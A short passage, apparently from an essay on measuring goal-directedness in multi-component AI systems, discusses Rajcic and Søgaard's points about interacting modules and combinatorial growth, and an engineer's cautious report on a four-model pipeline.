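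Their point about interaction is harder to answer. When two mice respond to each other, we can't work out the best move for either without a theory of what the other will do. The calculations also grow quickly, since ten modules with four options each have $4^{10}$ joint choices, over a million. An investigator can score a pair of programs exactly, but for a large system she will have to sample or simplify, and simplifying may remove the interactions that unite the parts.

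Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying behaviour in realistic simulations, and they accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. The engineer can meet that condition by reporting only that the pipeline's four models didn't jointly pursue low spending, speed or low waste in six weeks of ordinary orders, rather than claiming that the pipeline has no goal.
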